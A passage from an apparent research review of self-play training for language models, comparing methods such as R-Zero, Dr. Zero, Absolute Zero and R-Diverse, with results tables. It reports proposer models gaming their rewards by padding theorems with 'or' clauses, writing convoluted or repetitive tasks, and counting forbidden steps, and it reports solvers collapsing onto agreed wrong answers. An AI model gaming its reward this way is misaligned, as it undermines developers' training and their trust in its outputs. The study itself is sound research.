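| None | 17.1 | 7.0 | 25.2 |
| R-Zero, adapted | 24.3 | 24.8 | 47.3 |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1 | 42.9 | 59.7 |
| Tasks written by people | 95.7 | 49.6 | 62.7 |
| Explorer-Zero, then tasks written by people | 98.6 | 63.3 | 69.2 |

The adapted R-Zero takes the final state that most of the solver's attempts reach as the correct one. Its low scores suggest that this vote is unreliable in these environments, where most attempts fail. An ablation in ScienceWorld also suggests this. The solver scored 4.8% when the proposer wrote tasks without acting and a vote served as the check. Letting the proposer carry out its tasks raised the score to 24.7%, and adding the marked steps raised it to 42.9%. Adding the marked steps changed both the tasks and the solver's reward, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

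On AppWorld, the 3-point gap between training on proposed tasks and training on human-written tasks is about as large as the variation between repeated evaluations. On the other two benchmarks, human-written tasks were clearly better.

The saved state proves that the task is possible, but the description may not match that state. A filter requires every app and object in the description to appear in the proposer's own actions. It would still accept a description that left out a playlist's title, and a solver that chose a different title could then fail even though it followed the description.

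### Questions from documents

A system that practises answering factual questions needs an outside source for the answers, because facts about the world can't be derived from axioms or from the state of a simulator. *Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026) uses Wikipedia. The proposer receives one passage and a search tool, and writes a question and its answer. The solver receives only the question and the same search tool.

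The proposer used a passage about the businessman Robert Holmes à Court to generate the question "At which university did he graduate in agricultural science in 1962?", with Massey University as the answer. This is a one-hop question because the answer is in the passage. For a two-hop question, the proposer has to search for a further fact that depends on the first, such as the city where that university is.

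Only the proposer sees the passage, so unlike R-Zero's proposer, it can copy down the right answer to a question that the solver finds very hard. Questions can therefore get harder without their labels getting worse. Removing the passage lowered a 3B model's average score after one round from 30.4% to 24.5%, the largest drop from any change Yue and colleagues tried.

SPICE (2025) applies the same idea to general reasoning. Its proposer writes questions based on a large collection of documents, and its solver has to answer without seeing the documents. The Self-play SWE-RL paper says SPICE gets better results than self-play that uses no outside material, and argues that a model that interacts only with a Python interpreter can learn Python thoroughly but little else.

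A program checks whether the solver's answer exactly matches the proposer's, so if the proposer misreads its source, the solver is graded against a wrong answer. In the example, the passage names two universities before the words "where he graduated", and the proposer wrongly took them to mean the second. Yue and colleagues tell the proposer to support each step with a passage, and they give it no difficulty reward for a question that the solver never answers correctly. They acknowledge that incorrect and ambiguous answers still get through.

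With five attempts per question, the proposer's reward is 1 if one attempt succeeds and 0.25 if four do. Yue and colleagues also tried a reward that peaks when half of the attempts succeed. The average score on seven benchmarks fell from 30.4% to 29.5%, but one benchmark caused the whole drop, and the average on the other six rose slightly. This is further evidence that the exact target success rate makes little difference.

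Searching makes each attempt slow, so Dr. Zero also uses fewer of them. Standard GRPO would need to compare several questions from every passage. Dr. Zero writes one question per passage and compares it with others that have the same number of hops, much as Absolute Zero compares results within a task type. This cut one round of proposer training from 85 GPU-hours to 33, with almost the same final score.

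The table shows the average share of exactly correct answers on seven benchmarks, for two sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Method | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, no search | 13.4% | 18.1% |
| R-Zero with a search tool | 25.6% | – |
| Dr. Zero | 32.6% | 37.2% |
| Search-R1 (trained on human-written questions) | 32.7% | 38.4% |

Dr. Zero nearly matched Search-R1 overall. Its 3B model scored higher than Search-R1 on all three benchmarks of one-hop questions and lower on all four that need several hops. The 7B result comes from the second round of training, and the score fell to 36.0% in the third.

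### Images and tools

A proposer can also ask about an image, which is external to the model but doesn't come with an answer. In V-Zero, the proposer writes a multiple-choice question about an unlabelled image, often a geometry diagram, and gives its own quick answer. The solver reasons through the question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label, as in R-Zero.

Wang and colleagues use the quick answer in the proposer's reward. If c is the share of attempts that agree on the most common answer, the proposer earns the smaller of c and 1 − c when that answer matches the quick one, and half of c when it doesn't. The second rule favours questions on which the first guess is wrong and careful reasoning corrects it. It also favours questions on which the first guess is right and the solver keeps making the same mistake, because the reward doesn't depend on which answer is correct.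 The filter keeps only questions with agreement between 30% and 80%, so it discards a question on which all ten attempts agree on an answer different from the quick one, even though that question earns the proposer the maximum reward of 0.5.

After two rounds, a 7B model's average on six benchmarks rose from 49.9 to 51.9. Ordinary training on the same collection of images, with questions and answers from people, reached 50.8. A 3B model gained less than a point. These gains are small, but one ablation suggests that training the proposer matters. When the proposer was frozen, the 7B model's average on the two general benchmarks fell slightly below that of the untrained model.

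Tools can also make the solver more dependable. In *Agent0*, the proposer and solver start from the same model, and the solver can call external tools. As the tools let the solver do more, the proposer has to write more complex tasks that require them. This training improved Qwen3-8B-Base by 18% on mathematical reasoning and 24% on general reasoning. A tool can prevent arithmetic mistakes, but it can't check whether the question makes sense or whether the solver set up the right calculation.

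### Correct answers to tasks not worth setting

All of these checks certify answers, not whether a task was worth setting, and the proposers regularly found valid tasks of little value.

When the proposer in Self-play SWE-RL was asked only for bugs, it settled on superficial one-line changes, which gave the solver little to learn from. Yue and colleagues examined 500 questions from a version of R-Zero with a search tool and found that 95.6% needed only one hop. In Explorer-Zero, each marked step adds 0.3 to the proposer's reward. In one late example, the proposer marked logging in to a music app as a step, although the prompt had told it not to count such preparation, and the filter failed to catch this.

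In each case the researchers made up for this with their own idea of a good task. Self-play SWE-RL tells the proposer to delete substantial pieces of code or to undo past changes from the project's history. Dr. Zero sets a quota of 60% for prompts that ask for two or more hops. Choi and colleagues use their reference bugs.

OPT-Zero rewards the proposer for the structure of a problem, provided the problem is valid and its code gives the right answer. The reward depends on how many variables the problem uses, how many distinct constraints it has, and how much those constraints share variables. Two small problems pasted together score lower than one connected problem of the same size. OPT-Zero sets its size targets from problems that the solver currently gets right between a quarter and three quarters of the time, so the proposer gains little by making problems ever larger.

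Jiang and colleagues tested what this adds by rewarding the proposer only for whether its problem was correct. The trained model then scored 86.9% on the six benchmarks instead of 90.3%. With no proposer training, it scored 84.3%.

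## What happens when proposed tasks are broken, ambiguous or unsolvable?

A one-line bug or a padded subtask wastes training time but still has a right answer. Proposers also write tasks without one. An unsolvable task, such as proving a false statement, has no answer the solver could find. An ambiguous task has several defensible answers, but the answer key contains only one. The solve rate does not reliably identify either fault.

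### Impossible or merely very hard?

A solver with a 2% chance of success on each attempt at a task will fail eight attempts in a row about 85% of the time, making the task look impossible. If 20 of 100 proposed tasks are impossible and the solver has a 2% chance per attempt on the other 80, about 88 tasks will have no successes after eight attempts each. Discarding them removes all 20 impossible tasks, but also about 68 possible ones.

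Most systems accept the loss of some useful tasks and, like Absolute Zero, give the proposer no reward for a task that defeats every attempt. A similar rule in OPT-Zero discards more than half of the machine-checked problems, probably including useful ones. Jiang and colleagues compared several mixtures of the remaining problems and got the best results when half of the training set came from problems that the solver had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. Of the problems kept, these are the most similar to the discarded ones.

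The rule gives little protection against ambiguity. For example, a program might put three words into a Python set and return them as a list. Python can order the words in a set differently each time it starts, so there are six possible outputs, and the answer key holds whichever one came up. If the solver guesses among six equally likely orders, it matches the key one time in six, and at least one of eight attempts succeeds 77% of the time. Under Absolute Zero's reward, the proposer would earn 0.60 on average for this task. The highest average it can earn for any task is 0.65, so it earns almost as much for a question that reasoning can't settle as for an ideal one. Absolute Zero's second run of each program would catch this one five times in six.

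### Building a task around its solution

A system can avoid guessing whether a task is possible by accepting only tasks that come with a solution. Explorer-Zero does this by having the proposer complete each task first. Liu and colleagues measured a gain in science experiments and another in everyday apps, where the success rate rose from 29.5% to 45.8%. Success on household tasks rose from 59.3% to 65.7%, but this increase was smaller than the spread between repeated evaluations. Having the proposer act first also changed the answer key from a vote to a saved state, so it's unclear how much of the gains came from ensuring that tasks were solvable.

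A proposer that has to demonstrate each task can only set tasks it can do. Starting with a solution and building the task from it removes this limit. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy but recovering them from the product is hard, so someone who starts with the primes can set a puzzle they couldn't solve from the product alone.

*BenchEvolver* (2026) applies this idea to programming problems. The system takes an existing problem with a reference solution, and a language model changes the solution enough that the old method no longer works. The model then writes a problem statement and tests to fit the new solution, and the system runs that solution to get the expected outputs. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 96.5% of its attempts right on a set of hard problems and 56.8% on variants it had written from them. Part of that drop comes from selection, because the system kept only variants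 that lowered the scores of a panel of models including Gemini.

A reference solution guarantees that a problem has an answer, but not that the problem statement specifies it. Suppose the solution returns the longest word in a list, and the first such word if there is a tie, but the statement doesn't mention ties. To find such gaps, BenchEvolver gives a model only the statement and has it write a slow, simple program and separately predict the sample outputs. If these disagree with the reference solution, the system allows up to three repairs and rejects the problem if the disagreement remains. A slow, simple version is rarely possible for scientific code, so there a model solves the problem from the statement and has to pass at least half of the tests. This check can miss a mistake that the same model makes both times.

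When OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini wrote the solution before the problem statement, 97.7% of the accepted problems were valid, compared with 79.3% when it wrote the statement first. Writing the solution first also produced an accepted variant for 45 of the 65 original problems, compared with 29 when the statement came first. These validity percentages are estimates because another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged whether the problems were valid.

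The BenchEvolver team also trained OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b on problems the model had written itself. The model wrote harder versions of problems it had solved in all five attempts. The team kept a new version only if it lowered the model's success rate without reducing it to zero, so problems the model never solved were discarded even if they had a known solution. On 80 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, the model improved from 40.0% to 45.1% after training on 880 original problems, and to 48.7% when the training set also included 586 new ones. The extra 3.6 points are about three problems, and the scores are averages over two runs, using the checkpoint that did best on the test itself. The team ran only one round and never trained the model as a proposer, so the experiment doesn't show whether a proposer that learns from rewards would keep writing sound problems.

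A game that a model invents may have no solution. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has the proposer write a hint for each game and compares the solver's scores with and without it. If the solver does well only with the hint, the game is hard but possible. If it does badly both ways, the system treats the game as intractable, and the part of the proposer's reward for the hint's benefit is close to zero, like the regret for an unsolvable maze in PAIRED. A poor hint can make a solvable game look impossible, and with the smaller models the hints sometimes lowered the score.

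### Seven combinations of rewards and gate

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of removing these protections by varying the data gate and the two roles' rewards separately.

One model, Qwen3-4B-Base, both proposed and solved the tasks. In the main experiments, the solver predicted the output of a Python program, as in Absolute Zero's deduction tasks. The gate admitted a program only if it ran without error and gave the same output twice. With the gate off, the system accepted any proposal it could parse.

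Pu and colleagues gave the solver either a reward of 1 for matching the program's true output or a reward equal to the share of the 16 attempts in its group that gave the same answer. The proposer always earned 1 minus the solver's success rate over eight attempts. They judged that success against either the true output or the output the proposer had claimed.

They repeated the experiments in a toy language that the model had not seen before, with two whole-number variables and 15 operators, such as addition, maximum and "if". Every valid expression gives exactly one whole number, so outputs cannot be ambiguous. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

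| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Gate | Python | Toy language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| True output | True output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Claimed output | True output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
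| Claimed output | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, every gated run learned, and every ungated run ended up scoring far below the untrained model. The ungated runs' scores also collapsed on tests of two other skills, writing code and finding an input that produces a given output.

The toy results are less clear. The test had only 150 problems, so chance gives each score a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. Pu and colleagues judge the ungated run that scored 0.58 to be no better than the untrained model, but it solved only three fewer problems than the lowest-scoring gated run.

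### Two routes to collapse

On the first route, an agreement reward leads the solver to settle on a wrong answer. In the example of the three pairs, half of the attempts give the wrong answer, 90, and 30% give the correct answer, 15, so they receive average rewards of 0.5 and 0.3. The average reward over all attempts is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.36, so GRPO makes 90 more likely and 15 less likely until every attempt gives 90.

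Hwang and Hwang (2026) proved a general version of this in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, for an idealised model of training on one question. The answer that was most common at the start almost always takes over unless a strong enough extra term keeps the answers varied. Such a term can keep the correct answer among the samples, but it can't overturn a wrong majority if it treats all answers alike.

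In the ungated Python runs with the agreement reward, the solver's attempts agreed almost perfectly after about 200 steps, but almost none were right. This is worse than Hwang and Hwang's model would predict, because the most common answer to a program is sometimes correct. The solver probably learned a habit that carried over from one program to the next, as when Shafayat and colleagues' models ended up giving the same answer to every question. Pu and colleagues add that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks, so broken tasks came to give the solver more reward than sound ones.

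This collapse was faster when the proposer's reward used the true output, a result Pu and colleagues call the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They explain that a better-informed proposer writes clean, well-structured programs, on which the solver's attempts converge quickly. If the solver is rewarded only for agreement among its attempts, it then settles on a shared wrong answer sooner.

That explanation is hard to reconcile with the gate, which prevents the collapse even though it admits only clean programs. Another possible cause is the difference in incentives. A proposer graded on its own claims can earn the full reward by claiming a wrong output for an easy program. A proposer graded on true outputs has to find programs that the solver really gets wrong, and the solver's most common answer on those is usually wrong too. The paradox itself appears in only one pair of Python runs, and in the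 toy language the run with the better-informed proposer ended with the higher accuracy, 0.38 against 0.18.

Rewarding the solver for true outputs blocks this first route but not a second. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose results depended on the order of a set, on how Python displays decimal fractions, or on side effects. The recorded output of such a program depends partly on chance, so the solver can no longer learn from the reward whether its reasoning was right.

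Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained models on existing maths problems with wrong answer keys. When the keys were random numbers, a 7B maths model's accuracy fell 7 to 28 points below its level before training. When the keys were a model's wrong answers, the trained model scored 8 to 10 points lower than one trained on correct keys.

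The toy language rules out this second route because its expressions can't have ambiguous outputs. Without the gate, the solvers graded on true outputs stayed near their starting accuracy and didn't clearly improve, so the gate may have helped learning even where it wasn't needed for stability.

### How much can a gate leak?

Pu and colleagues then let the gate admit a fixed percentage of the programs that failed its check. They used the agreement reward for the solver and based the proposer's reward on claimed outputs, so neither reward used the ground truth.

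With a 5% leak, the gap between the solver's training reward and its accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on unseen Python programs hardly changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. It was still 0.651 with a 20% leak, but fell to 0.004 with a 40% leak.

A broader score that averaged several kinds of test rose from 0.313 to 0.619 with a strict gate, but only to 0.329 with the 40% leak, so that leak removed nearly all of the benefit of training. The score fell below its starting value only with a 70% leak. Pu and colleagues conclude that the broader score can hide a collapse. The gap in training was an earlier warning sign, but calculating it requires the true outputs, which a system that relies on agreement doesn't have.

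The leak percentages also understate how many bad tasks can reach the solver, because they measure the share of failing programs that the gate admits rather than the share of admitted programs that are bad. If half of the proposals fail the check, a 5% leak makes about 5% of the admitted programs bad. If nine in ten fail, the same leak makes 31% of them bad.

In another run, the gate stayed strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5%. Accuracy matched the strict run until step 400, but by step 500 it was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for the strict run. This is odd, because a 5% leak from the first step did almost no harm. Pu and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the difference may be due to the leak's timing or to chance.

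Training on fixed tasks seems to tolerate errors better. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that random checking errors slow learning without stopping it, as long as the share of wrong answers accepted plus the share of right answers rejected is less than 1. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), reversing the checker's verdicts for up to 15% of groups lowered the best validation reward by less than 2 points.

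Pu and colleagues argue that self-play is more fragile because bad tasks enter the training pool and influence what the proposer writes next. This is plausible, but their comparison doesn't establish it. The formula in *Rate or Fate?* concerns errors in judging answers, whereas letting bad tasks into the pool is an error in selecting tasks, and the solver in these runs had no checker.

### Does the gate matter more than the reward?

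Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough for stability under every reward they tested, and that none of those rewards is enough without it. The Python results fit both conclusions, but they come from only one 4B model trained for at most 700 steps. The researchers tested only three reward combinations with the gate on, leaving out the one that pairs a solver graded on true outputs with a proposer graded on its own claims.

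In all four ungated combinations, the proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, even when the solver never succeeds, so an impossible task earns the maximum. Absolute Zero gives no reward for such tasks, and Self-play SWE-RL penalizes them. Pu and colleagues tested neither rule. Either would remove the incentive to write impossible tasks, but the proposer could still earn a good reward for a program with a few possible outputs, so their case for a gate is strongest for ambiguous tasks.

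R-Zero's performance also dropped much less without its filter, perhaps because its solver trained for only 45 steps, while the collapses in Python took about 200. The filter doesn't test whether questions are valid.

The claim that a gate is sufficient has more evidence against it. In experiments by Shafayat and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues, majority voting collapsed even on existing problems, which should pass almost any validity check. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of rewards without answer keys in which every reward tested eventually caused collapse on large training sets, even the most stable by about step 1,000. Pu and colleagues' gated runs may have been too short to reach that point.

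Rewards can also fail in systems that don't use voting. In one *PhysEvolve* (2026) experiment, a model answered questions about simulated motion and earned partial credit for close answers. On questions that asked it to predict what happens next, its average reward was 0.373 over 100 rounds, but it never gave an exact answer. On two other types of question, it often gave a stock answer, such as a starting velocity of zero, and earned average rewards of 0.664 and 0.787 with fewer than 7% of answers exactly right. Filtering the questions would not have fixed this, because the fault was in the scoring.

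The model eventually stopped improving even with a strict gate. In the run with true outputs for both roles, accuracy rose quickly for 160 steps, then more slowly until about step 440 as the solver reused old tasks, and then levelled off. Late in the strict-gate run of the leak experiment, fewer than 1% of the 128 proposals per step entered the training set, or about one new task per step. Pu and colleagues attribute the shortage of new tasks to a mismatch between the tasks and the solver's level, because small leaks did not increase the share of proposals that entered. They suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside the loop.

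## Why do proposers drift toward trivial, repetitive or convoluted tasks?

Many tasks that pass a strict gate still teach the solver nothing. A long, pointless calculation, like the program with forty trivial changes, can earn the proposer as much reward as a problem that needs a new skill, and it is much easier to write.

Suppose the solver carries out a simple step correctly 98% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. It then solves a 40-step task about 45% of the time, close to R-Zero's target. It solves a 67-step task about 26% of the time, which is where Absolute Zero's expected reward peaks. If practice raises accuracy to 99% per step, the proposer can restore the 40-step task's old solve rate by doubling its length to 80 steps. It can keep earning reward this way without writing a different kind of task.

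Reinforcement learning also encourages repetition. A reward based only on solve rate doesn't favor new tasks over variations of old ones, so the proposer can keep earning reward with similar tasks for as long as the solver fails them often enough.

### Programs that look harder than they are

Zhao and colleagues show an abduction task that Absolute Zero's proposer had described as needing long, multi-step reasoning. The program, about 50 lines long, is supposed to rebuild a matrix from a jumbled list, and its comments mention hill-climbing patterns and a final mathematical transformation. But the program uses only the length of the list, and the final step changes nothing. Any list of 20 items is therefore a correct answer for the output in the example.

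Zhao and colleagues tried to make the programs build on one another, in a variant they later dropped. In about half of the deduction and abduction proposals, the model had to write a program that called one to three earlier ones. The model often wrote a program that just returned the earlier program's result, so the new task was no harder than the old one. A filter rejected programs that ignored the earlier ones, but programs that only called them still passed. They suggested also rejecting a program whose output matches the earlier program's, but did not test this. A proposer could probably get around that rule by adding 1 to the result.

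Some flaws in the programs were useful. Certain programs gave away the answer in values stored outside the main function, and others had comments explaining the code. Performance dropped when Zhao and colleagues removed the stored values, and dropped significantly when they removed the comments. They suggest that the comments are hints that make some otherwise impossible tasks solvable, and that the solver may learn from reasoning towards an answer it can already see. They also saw signs of collapse when they filled the proposer's prompt with recent programs instead of a random selection.

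### Theorems padded with "or"

Absolute Zero ran for 500 steps. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained for much longer to find out whether self-play keeps improving with more computation. They used their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, to train a model to prove as many as possible of 3,323 target theorems in Lean. The targets came from a public collection of maths problems translated into Lean by software, from which the researchers removed the easy ones and those that appeared to be false.

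The method has three roles: a solver, a proposer and a Guide, which judges the quality of proposed theorems. All three start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model already trained to write Lean proofs. Each round has four steps.

1. For each target that the solver has not yet proved, the proposer writes a simpler theorem that should help to prove it.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new theorem, and Lean checks the proofs.
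3. The Guide compares each new theorem with its target and scores it.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs of theorems that it solved in at most half of its attempts. The proposer trains on a difficulty score multiplied by the Guide's score.

The difficulty score is 1 minus the solve rate, or 0 if the solver never succeeds or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. The Guide rates a theorem's relevance to its target from 0 to 5, the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4, and whether it has unnecessary assumptions as 0 or 1. It combines them as follows:

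Guide's score = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

The Guide's score can't go below 0, and it is automatically 0 if the complexity is 3 or 4. Suppose the Guide gives a score of 6 to a theorem with relevance 4, complexity 1 and no unnecessary assumptions. If the solver proves the theorem in two of eight attempts, its difficulty score is 0.75, and the product of the two scores is 4.5. An equally difficult theorem gets 0 if its conclusion is sprawling enough to raise its complexity to 3 or 4.

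The main run lasted more than 230 rounds and generated over 6 billion tokens. Bailey and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of targets the solver had proved at least once, and estimated from it that the share would reach 67.1% with unlimited training. They report this as 7% higher than the estimate for a solver trained only on the targets. The solver trained only on the targets failed to prove 1,346 of them in 4 million attempts, and Self-Guided Self-Play proved almost 10% of these after 8 million. After 6.3 million attempts, its 7B model had proved more targets than a 671B model from the same family did with four attempts at each. This comparison favours the small model because it had practised on those targets for many rounds.

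Bailey and colleagues then removed the Guide and rewarded the proposer only for difficulty. After about 4 million attempts, the proposer began to write many more theorems that the solver could use for training, but these theorems did not help the solver prove more targets. Over 80% of them had conclusions that joined several statements with "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the targets. The average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of a target's. For one target involving side lengths, the proposer trained with the Guide wrote a related theorem that assumed the sides were in order, which is a useful case to prove first. The proposer trained without the Guide wrote a convoluted set of alternatives.

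A proposer can pad a provable theorem with extra clauses joined by "or". If A is true, then "A or B or C" is true whatever B and C are, so the theorem stays provable, but each added clause gives the solver another way to waste an attempt. Lean accepts the result because every proof is still valid.

The Guide had a small effect on the number of targets proved. Without it, the estimated final share was 65.5%, 1.6 points lower than with it. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the main run's curve to random halves of its data, the estimate had a standard deviation of 1.1%, and leaving out the last 30% of the run lowered it by 1.6%, so the difference is weak evidence. The run with the Guide was ahead at every point in training, which is stronger evidence, but each version appears to have run only once.

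People also did some of the Guide's work. During a long test run, the researchers looked for flaws in the proposed theorems and rewrote the Guide's prompt to penalise them. Under the final rubric, conclusions with several unrelated "or" clauses get high complexity ratings. The experiment shows that a model can enforce a rule against a known kind of padding throughout a long run, but not that it would have noticed the padding unaided. The Guide was also frozen, and Bailey and colleagues expect that it would need to learn too for the method to solve the hardest problems.

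Most of the benefit came from showing the proposer the targets, which are ultimately human-written problems, rather than from the Guide. In one run, there was no Guide and the proposer received only a general request for an interesting theorem. It wrote many theorems that the solver found difficult but could sometimes prove, yet the solver proved no more targets than it did when it trained on the targets alone. When the proposer saw the targets but there was no Guide, the solver did substantially better.

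### When the solver stops varying its answers

A proposer can also stop learning because of the solver. Bailey and colleagues repeated their experiment but trained the solver with CISPO, a relative of GRPO. The solver soon became nearly deterministic, writing almost the same proof on every attempt at a theorem. If all eight attempts are the same, they either all succeed or all fail.

Solve rates therefore bunched at 0 and 1, where the proposer receives no reward. With almost no rewards to compare, the proposer could not learn which theorems to write, and the solver performed about as well as one trained with CISPO on the targets alone. With the original training rule, the solver's attempts stayed varied, and the proposer learned to write theorems with a range of solve rates. Bailey and colleagues suggest that CISPO could work with an added term that keeps the solver's outputs varied, but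 they did not test this.

### Collapse onto one kind of puzzle

The proposer can also lose its variety, even when it can't write clutter. *Learnable Curricula via Self-Play for Verifiable Reasoning Tasks*, a Stanford course project by Kai Wen, used Countdown puzzles, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 3, 7 and 25 can reach 46 with 3 × 7 + 25. The solver was a small language model with half a billion weights. The proposer was a network of about 70,000 weights that didn't write text. It chose how many numbers a puzzle had and how large the numbers and the target were, and an ordinary program then generated solvable puzzles.

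The proposer's reward was p(1 − p), where p is the solver's success rate, plus a small bonus for varying its choices. The proposer soon settled on a single difficult setting. The solver's accuracy on the test puzzles fell from 48.9% after 25 steps to 40.5% after 100, while a solver trained on a fixed, curated collection reached 59.0%. All the puzzles had solutions, and the reward was the theoretically recommended one for a single task. But the reward gave the proposer no reason to consider what the solver had already practised.

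| Source of training puzzles | Solver's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Curated collection | 59.0% |
| Random settings | 49.4% |
| Proposer with a weak variety bonus | 40.5% |
| Proposer with a bonus 10 times stronger | 50.5% |
| Proposer with a bonus 30 times stronger | 51.4% |
| Proposer with a bonus 30 times stronger, half curated puzzles | 58.3% |

The stronger bonus prevented the collapse, but the solver only matched one trained on randomly chosen settings. The rest of the recovery came from the curated puzzles, which resembled the test. Differences of a few points mean little because the test had only 50 puzzles. The project provides better evidence for the diagnosis than for the proposer, which never clearly outperformed random choice.

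### One skill in many disguises

R-Zero's repetition penalty misses reworded questions, and because it covers only one batch, it also misses old questions that return in a later round. Li, He and colleagues (2026) found both problems in *R-Diverse*. They asked GPT-4o whether each new R-Zero question was a duplicate, given the three most similar questions from earlier rounds. The share judged to be duplicates rose from 71% to 84% during training, even though R-Zero's own penalty was falling.

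These percentages depend on a broad definition of a duplicate. The instructions told GPT-4o to count two questions as duplicates if they used the same core method, and to lean towards "duplicate" when in doubt, so two different problems that both need the quadratic formula would count. A growing stock of old questions also makes a close match more likely. The rise in R-Zero's duplicate percentage is more informative than its level, and a fall under the same test would be better evidence still.

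The printed questions show how wording can hide repetition. Three questions ask for the number of ways to arrange the letters of "MATHEMATICS" with no two vowels adjacent, and they differ only in phrasing such as "Find the number of ways" or "How many ways are there". Another group asks for the smallest n for which n, n + 1 and n + 2 are divisible by three given numbers, respectively. With 3, 4 and 5 the answer is 3, with 5, 7 and 11 it is 20, and with 3, 5 and 7 it is 54, but the method is the same. Another pair asks how many ways there are to paint a row of houses so that neighbours differ in colour, one with 10 houses and three colours and the other with 20 houses and 10 colours.

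R-Diverse detects reworded questions by comparing their solutions instead of their wording. A code model translates each question into a short Python function, turning the numbers into inputs and replacing words such as "apples" with neutral names. A second model converts each function into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that similar functions have similar embeddings. A puzzle about chickens and rabbits produces nearly the same function as one about cars and motorcycles, because counting heads and legs takes the same steps as counting vehicles and wheels.

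To stop the proposer from bringing back old questions, R-Diverse keeps a memory of earlier ones. The penalty depends on a new question's similarity to its closest match and on its average similarity to everything in the memory:

penalty = ½ × (highest similarity − 0.5) + ½ × (average similarity − 0.25)

Negative terms count as 0. A question with a highest similarity of 0.9 and an average of 0.35 loses 0.25, half of R-Diverse's largest difficulty reward. Earlier questions also make up 30% of the solver's training set, so that it doesn't lose old skills as the questions change.

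With these changes, GPT-4o's duplicate rate fell from 59% to 53% over training. The questions still got harder, and the solver's accuracy on each new set stayed between 47% and 51%, so difficulty remained near its target despite the penalties. The table gives the average score on seven maths tests.

| Base model | Untrained | R-Zero, three rounds | R-Zero, five rounds | R-Diverse, three rounds | R-Diverse, five rounds |
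|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 42.6 | 49.1 | 42.9 | 50.7 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 49.2 | 54.7 | 53.1 | 55.4 | 56.5 |

After three rounds the advantage was small, 1.6 points for the 4B model and 0.7 for the 8B model. R-Diverse mainly prevented the later decline. Its 4B model scored 3.0 points lower without the memory and 2.1 points lower without the comparison of solutions. Li and colleagues note that the comparison works only for questions that can be expressed as code, so it would be harder to apply to legal arguments, for example.

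### Examples written by people

Showing a proposer good questions may make it less likely to drift away from them. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang et al., 2025) describes R-Few, which adds zero to five human-labelled questions to each of the proposer's prompts. The examples come from WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions mined from the web. R-Few uses 1% or 5% of the collection, so "minimal" means about 2,300 or 11,600 questions.

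Yu and colleagues also tracked the questions in R-Zero. Over the first 50 training steps, a measure of variety based on pairs of neighbouring words fell from 35 to below 20. It rose again only because the questions became much longer, and longer questions contain more different pairs of words. Questions from both R-Zero and R-Few became harder for a fixed solver, but R-Few's stayed about the same length, so its proposer raised the difficulty without padding.

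| Average of nine tests | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few with 1% of the collection | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few with 5% of the collection | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE (questions based on documents) | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| Training on the whole collection | 54.3 | 56.0 |

R-Few's 8B model did slightly better with 5% of the labelled questions than another model did with all of them, though the 4B model did clearly worse. But R-Few uses these examples both to guide the proposer and to train the solver directly, with extra weight. No experiment removed them from the proposer's prompt while keeping them in the solver's training, so the benefit may come partly from ordinary practice on good questions. Training the proposer did help. Without it, the 8B model's score fell by 3.0 points in maths and 1.5 on the general tests according to the ablation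 table, or by 1.9 and 1.0 according to the text.

### Blocking words at random

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* argues that such systems stagnate because they lack new things to learn, not because they optimise the reward poorly. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, accordingly leave the reward alone and restrict what the proposer can write. Their method blocks a random 15% or 25% of the model's vocabulary, except for tokens needed for formatting. The blocked tokens change with each batch, so the proposer can't rely on a fixed template or learn a fixed way around the restriction.

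They tested this in a version of R-Zero whose solver trains to match the proposer's own stated answer instead of the majority vote. Without blocking, most of the collapse happened between the first and second rounds, despite R-Zero's repetition penalty. The questions also became too easy. With the 8B models, average agreement among the solver's answers rose from 0.71 to 0.92 in one round, and by the fifth round only 6.4% of the questions had agreement in the useful range of 0.3 to 0.7. One fifth-round question asks how many batches of cookies Sarah needs to make 60 if each batch fills five trays of 12 (the answer is one).

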